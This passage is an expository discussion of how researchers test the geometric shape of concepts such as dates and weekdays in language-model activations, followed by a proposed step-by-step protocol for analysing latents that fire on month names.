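The best-fitting shape is the one with the lowest stress. Tiblias and colleagues compared seven candidates: a line, a semicircle, a logarithmic version of each, two kinds of circle, and a set of equidistant clusters. They projected to three dimensions and tested every layer of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

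Their prompts describe three people who do something at different times, then ask about one of them. For calendar dates, a circle fit best in nearly every model. For durations from a day to four years, a logarithmic line usually fit best, although the researchers caution that their labels were themselves spaced logarithmically. When they kept the dates but asked who was born in a particular season, the activations at the end of the prompt formed clusters instead of a circle. The same concept can have different shapes at different points in a prompt, so two groups of researchers who disagree about a shape may both be right.

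Competing shapes often had close scores, and repeated cross-validation left ties. Tiblias and colleagues therefore resampled the data 500 times and tested whether the winner's average rank differed from the others'. This gave a winner for each task. But resampling adds no new observations, and with enough repetitions even a tiny difference in stress becomes statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters more than its significance. The researchers suggest that a model may hold several valid geometries at once.

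The controls with randomised labels had much higher stress, which rules out the simplest kind of overfitting. A subtler kind can still occur when a concept has few values. Suppose a model represents the seven weekdays as perpendicular directions, all equally far apart. A linear projection can send each direction to any point, including the corners of a heptagon in calendar order. New prompts about the same days would land on the same corners, so a circle would fit with low stress even though the model doesn't arrange the days in a ring.

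A projection fitted to place the seven days of the week on a circle can succeed even if the days have perpendicular directions and form no ring. Refitting it with the days in different orders would expose this. All 360 cyclic orders would fit equally well if the directions were perpendicular, whereas calendar order should fit best if the ring were real. Assigning random labels to individual prompts would not, because no projection could fit them. One could also fit the projection on six days and check where the seventh lands, since its position can be predicted from the others only if the days form a real ring in a plane.

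The list of candidates limits this method too. None of the seven is a branching tree with several levels, a filled patch or a pair of crossed attributes, so the method could not have reported a second parent. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that the method tests hypotheses and does not discover new shapes. Adding shapes is easy, though, because each needs only a formula for *d*. For crossed attributes, *d*² could be the number of attributes on which two items differ. In a separate test on cities, the researchers added several candidates for the surface of the Earth, and a sphere fit best in all three models.

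### An order of analysis for one cluster of latents

No established protocol combines these methods. The following order is a proposal, illustrated with a group of latents that fire on the names of months.

1. Choose the object and the distance. One could project the model's activations onto the space that the group's dictionary directions span, then average them for each month over two independent sets of prompts. The prompts should all ask the same kind of question, since the question can change the shape. It is best to write down the candidate shapes, and whether each calls for plain or squared distances, before looking at a plot.

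2. Run the nulls and the planted controls. The nulls are shuffled distances and random points with the same spread along each principal component. The controls are the six structures from the table, rebuilt with twelve items and with as much noise as the two sets of prompts show. They reveal which shapes the tests can separate in this setting. For example, if every month has its own offset of length 1, a ring of radius 1 gives a bar of length 0.73, while months stacked on four season corners give one of 0.45. If the noise blurs that difference, the length of the bar cannot decide between them.

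3. Run the three tests on the real months. The quartet scores should include both δ and the ratio, and each set of prompts should have its own split network. If persistent homology finds a loop, CIRCOL can compare it with candidate angles such as the time of year. Grande and Meilă designed its output to flag loops that none of the supplied candidates explains, which would be a sign that the list is too short.

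4. Compare the shapes on months left out of the fit. The candidates should include at least a ring, a tree, a plane, season attributes and a star with equal distances. The difference between the two sets of prompts shows how accurate any prediction could be. If two shapes predict the missing distances about equally well, the right result is that the data do not decide between them. One could then add items on which they disagree, or examine which latents fire together.

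5. Intervene. If later layers read the month from a ring, moving February's activation a twelfth of a turn should make the model answer as if the month were March. If the plane holds only season attributes, the same move might change answers about the season but should leave the month as February.

The last step needs a specific change like this one. Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the subspaces they had found, some of them only two-dimensional, and the model's accuracy fell. The same noise in random subspaces with fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the subspaces carry information the model uses, but noise would do the same damage whether the points formed a ring, four corners or twelve separate clusters. Even a successful rotation from February to March would not show that the points between them mean anything. That would take a test like the one Gupta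 and colleagues ran on the weekdays, using inputs that ought to fall between the months.
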